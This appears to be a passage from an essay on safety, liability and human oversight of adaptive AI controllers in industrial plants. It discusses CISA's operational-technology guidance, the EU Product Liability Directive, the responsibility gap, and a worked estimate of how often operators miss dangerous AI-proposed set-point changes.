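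If an adaptive program doubles the robot's speed and the brakes are no stronger, the stopping time doubles to 0.6 seconds and the stopping distance rises to 0.6 metres. The minimum distance is then 2.02 metres. Either the protective zone must grow with the speed, or a speed limit must apply regardless of what the program learns, and neither safeguard requires a person to act.

A person has direct control when programming a robot from inside its working area. The robot moves slowly, and only while the person holds a three-position switch in its middle position. It stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright, so the control still works when the person panics. This method is better suited to robot arms than to equipment such as distillation columns.

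### Guidance from cybersecurity agencies and Chinese work on testing

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) gives more specific, voluntary guidance to plants that supply water, power and other essential services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Europe and New Zealand. The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

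The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, which could reveal a loose thermometer. They also advise buyers to negotiate conditions under which the operator can switch AI features off, and to require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice.

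CISA and its partners want companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They acknowledge that with such systems a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to bring a person in. This is better than expecting someone to watch continuously, but it works only if the threshold leaves enough time to respond. The agencies also call for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, though manual control is a realistic fallback only if operators regularly practise it.

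Recent public discussion in China has included testing the agents themselves. According to CGTN, a forum on the subject in Beijing in December 2026 was part of a conference co-hosted by the Internet Society of China and the World Data Organization. An agent can be reliable in nearly every test and still act too fast for anyone to stop it when it fails, a problem that only a test with an operator would detect.

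### Who pays when a machine causes harm

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product, except for free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

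Suppose a supplier's update makes the paint oven overshoot its target temperature, and hot air burns the operator who opens the door. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product came onto the market. Under the new Directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

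A manufacturer can also be liable for harm caused by what a product learns later. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes, so arguing that nobody could have predicted the behaviour is a weak defence.

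An injured operator would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a neural network. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

The Directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so contracts and insurance still govern losses such as a spoiled batch or a wrecked distillation column. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. An injured operator who missed an alarm may therefore have to argue about what a person in that position could realistically have done.

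### Whether operators can answer for what they cannot control

We usually blame people only if they could have known what was happening and could have acted differently. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine this practice because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict them, so nobody has enough control to be responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even one with little control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases was the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

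Operators can be responsible for failing to act even when they could not have predicted what the machine would do. If a learned controller starts to overheat the oven, and the operator has a clear warning, a working switch and ten free minutes, it is fair to hold the operator responsible for doing nothing. The captain of Flight 006 likewise had instruments that showed the growing bank. But it would be unfair to hold the reactor operator who needs five and a half minutes and has only four responsible for the trip, and doing so would not help the next operator act faster.

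The better rule is to base accountability on actual control, meaning the information, authority and time a person had. The manufacturer controls the learning method and the built-in limits. The employer controls how many cells one person looks after, how much training they get and whether anyone has timed their response. The operator controls only what they do under those conditions. By this rule, a supplier cannot shift responsibility by adding a ten-minute veto window that busy operators will usually miss.

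A Swiss court came close to applying this rule after the Überlingen collision. The air traffic controller had given the fatal instruction but had not decided the staffing or maintenance that night. A bereaved father killed him in 2004. In 2007, the court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide and acquitted four more.

A serious objection is that control may be divided among so many parties that each can blame another. Strict liability partly solves this for injuries, because it does not require finding someone who controlled the event, but it does not settle who should face discipline or prosecution. Employers may also reasonably fear that operators will pay less attention if they no longer answer for results. Operators would still answer for acts within their power, however, such as disabling a trip without permission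 or ignoring a clear alarm.

### Whether the required oversight works

There is some evidence that human oversight can work, although *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on it without any evidence. In the 1993 flight simulation, people relied on the automation too much when they had other work, as most operators do, but not when monitoring was their only task.

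Article 14 addresses this weakness mainly by requiring providers to enable people to stay aware of it. Awareness seems a poor remedy for operators who stop checking because they are busy, and authority does not help someone who cannot tell a good decision from a bad one. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly says that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is not always clear how a model reached its result.

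The word "effectively" in paragraph 1 could support a stricter reading, in which the company has to measure whether oversight works. Suppose an agent proposes 60 set-point changes per shift, of which one in 200 is dangerous. The company secretly adds 40 harmless test errors over three months, and the operators catch 12 of them, or 30 percent. If they are no better with real errors, then on average

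60 × (1 / 200) × 0.7 = 0.21

dangerous changes get past them per shift, or about one every five shifts. At a detection rate of 90 percent, one would still get through about every 33 shifts. A log of approvals and a certificate of training would look the same in both cases.

The Machinery Regulation already sets out how manufacturers must respond to such results. They must first remove hazards or reduce them through design, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the remaining risks. A supplier that learned of the 30 percent would therefore have to limit the set-points the agent can choose, or fit protection that works even when the operator clicks "OK", rather than add another warning to the manual.
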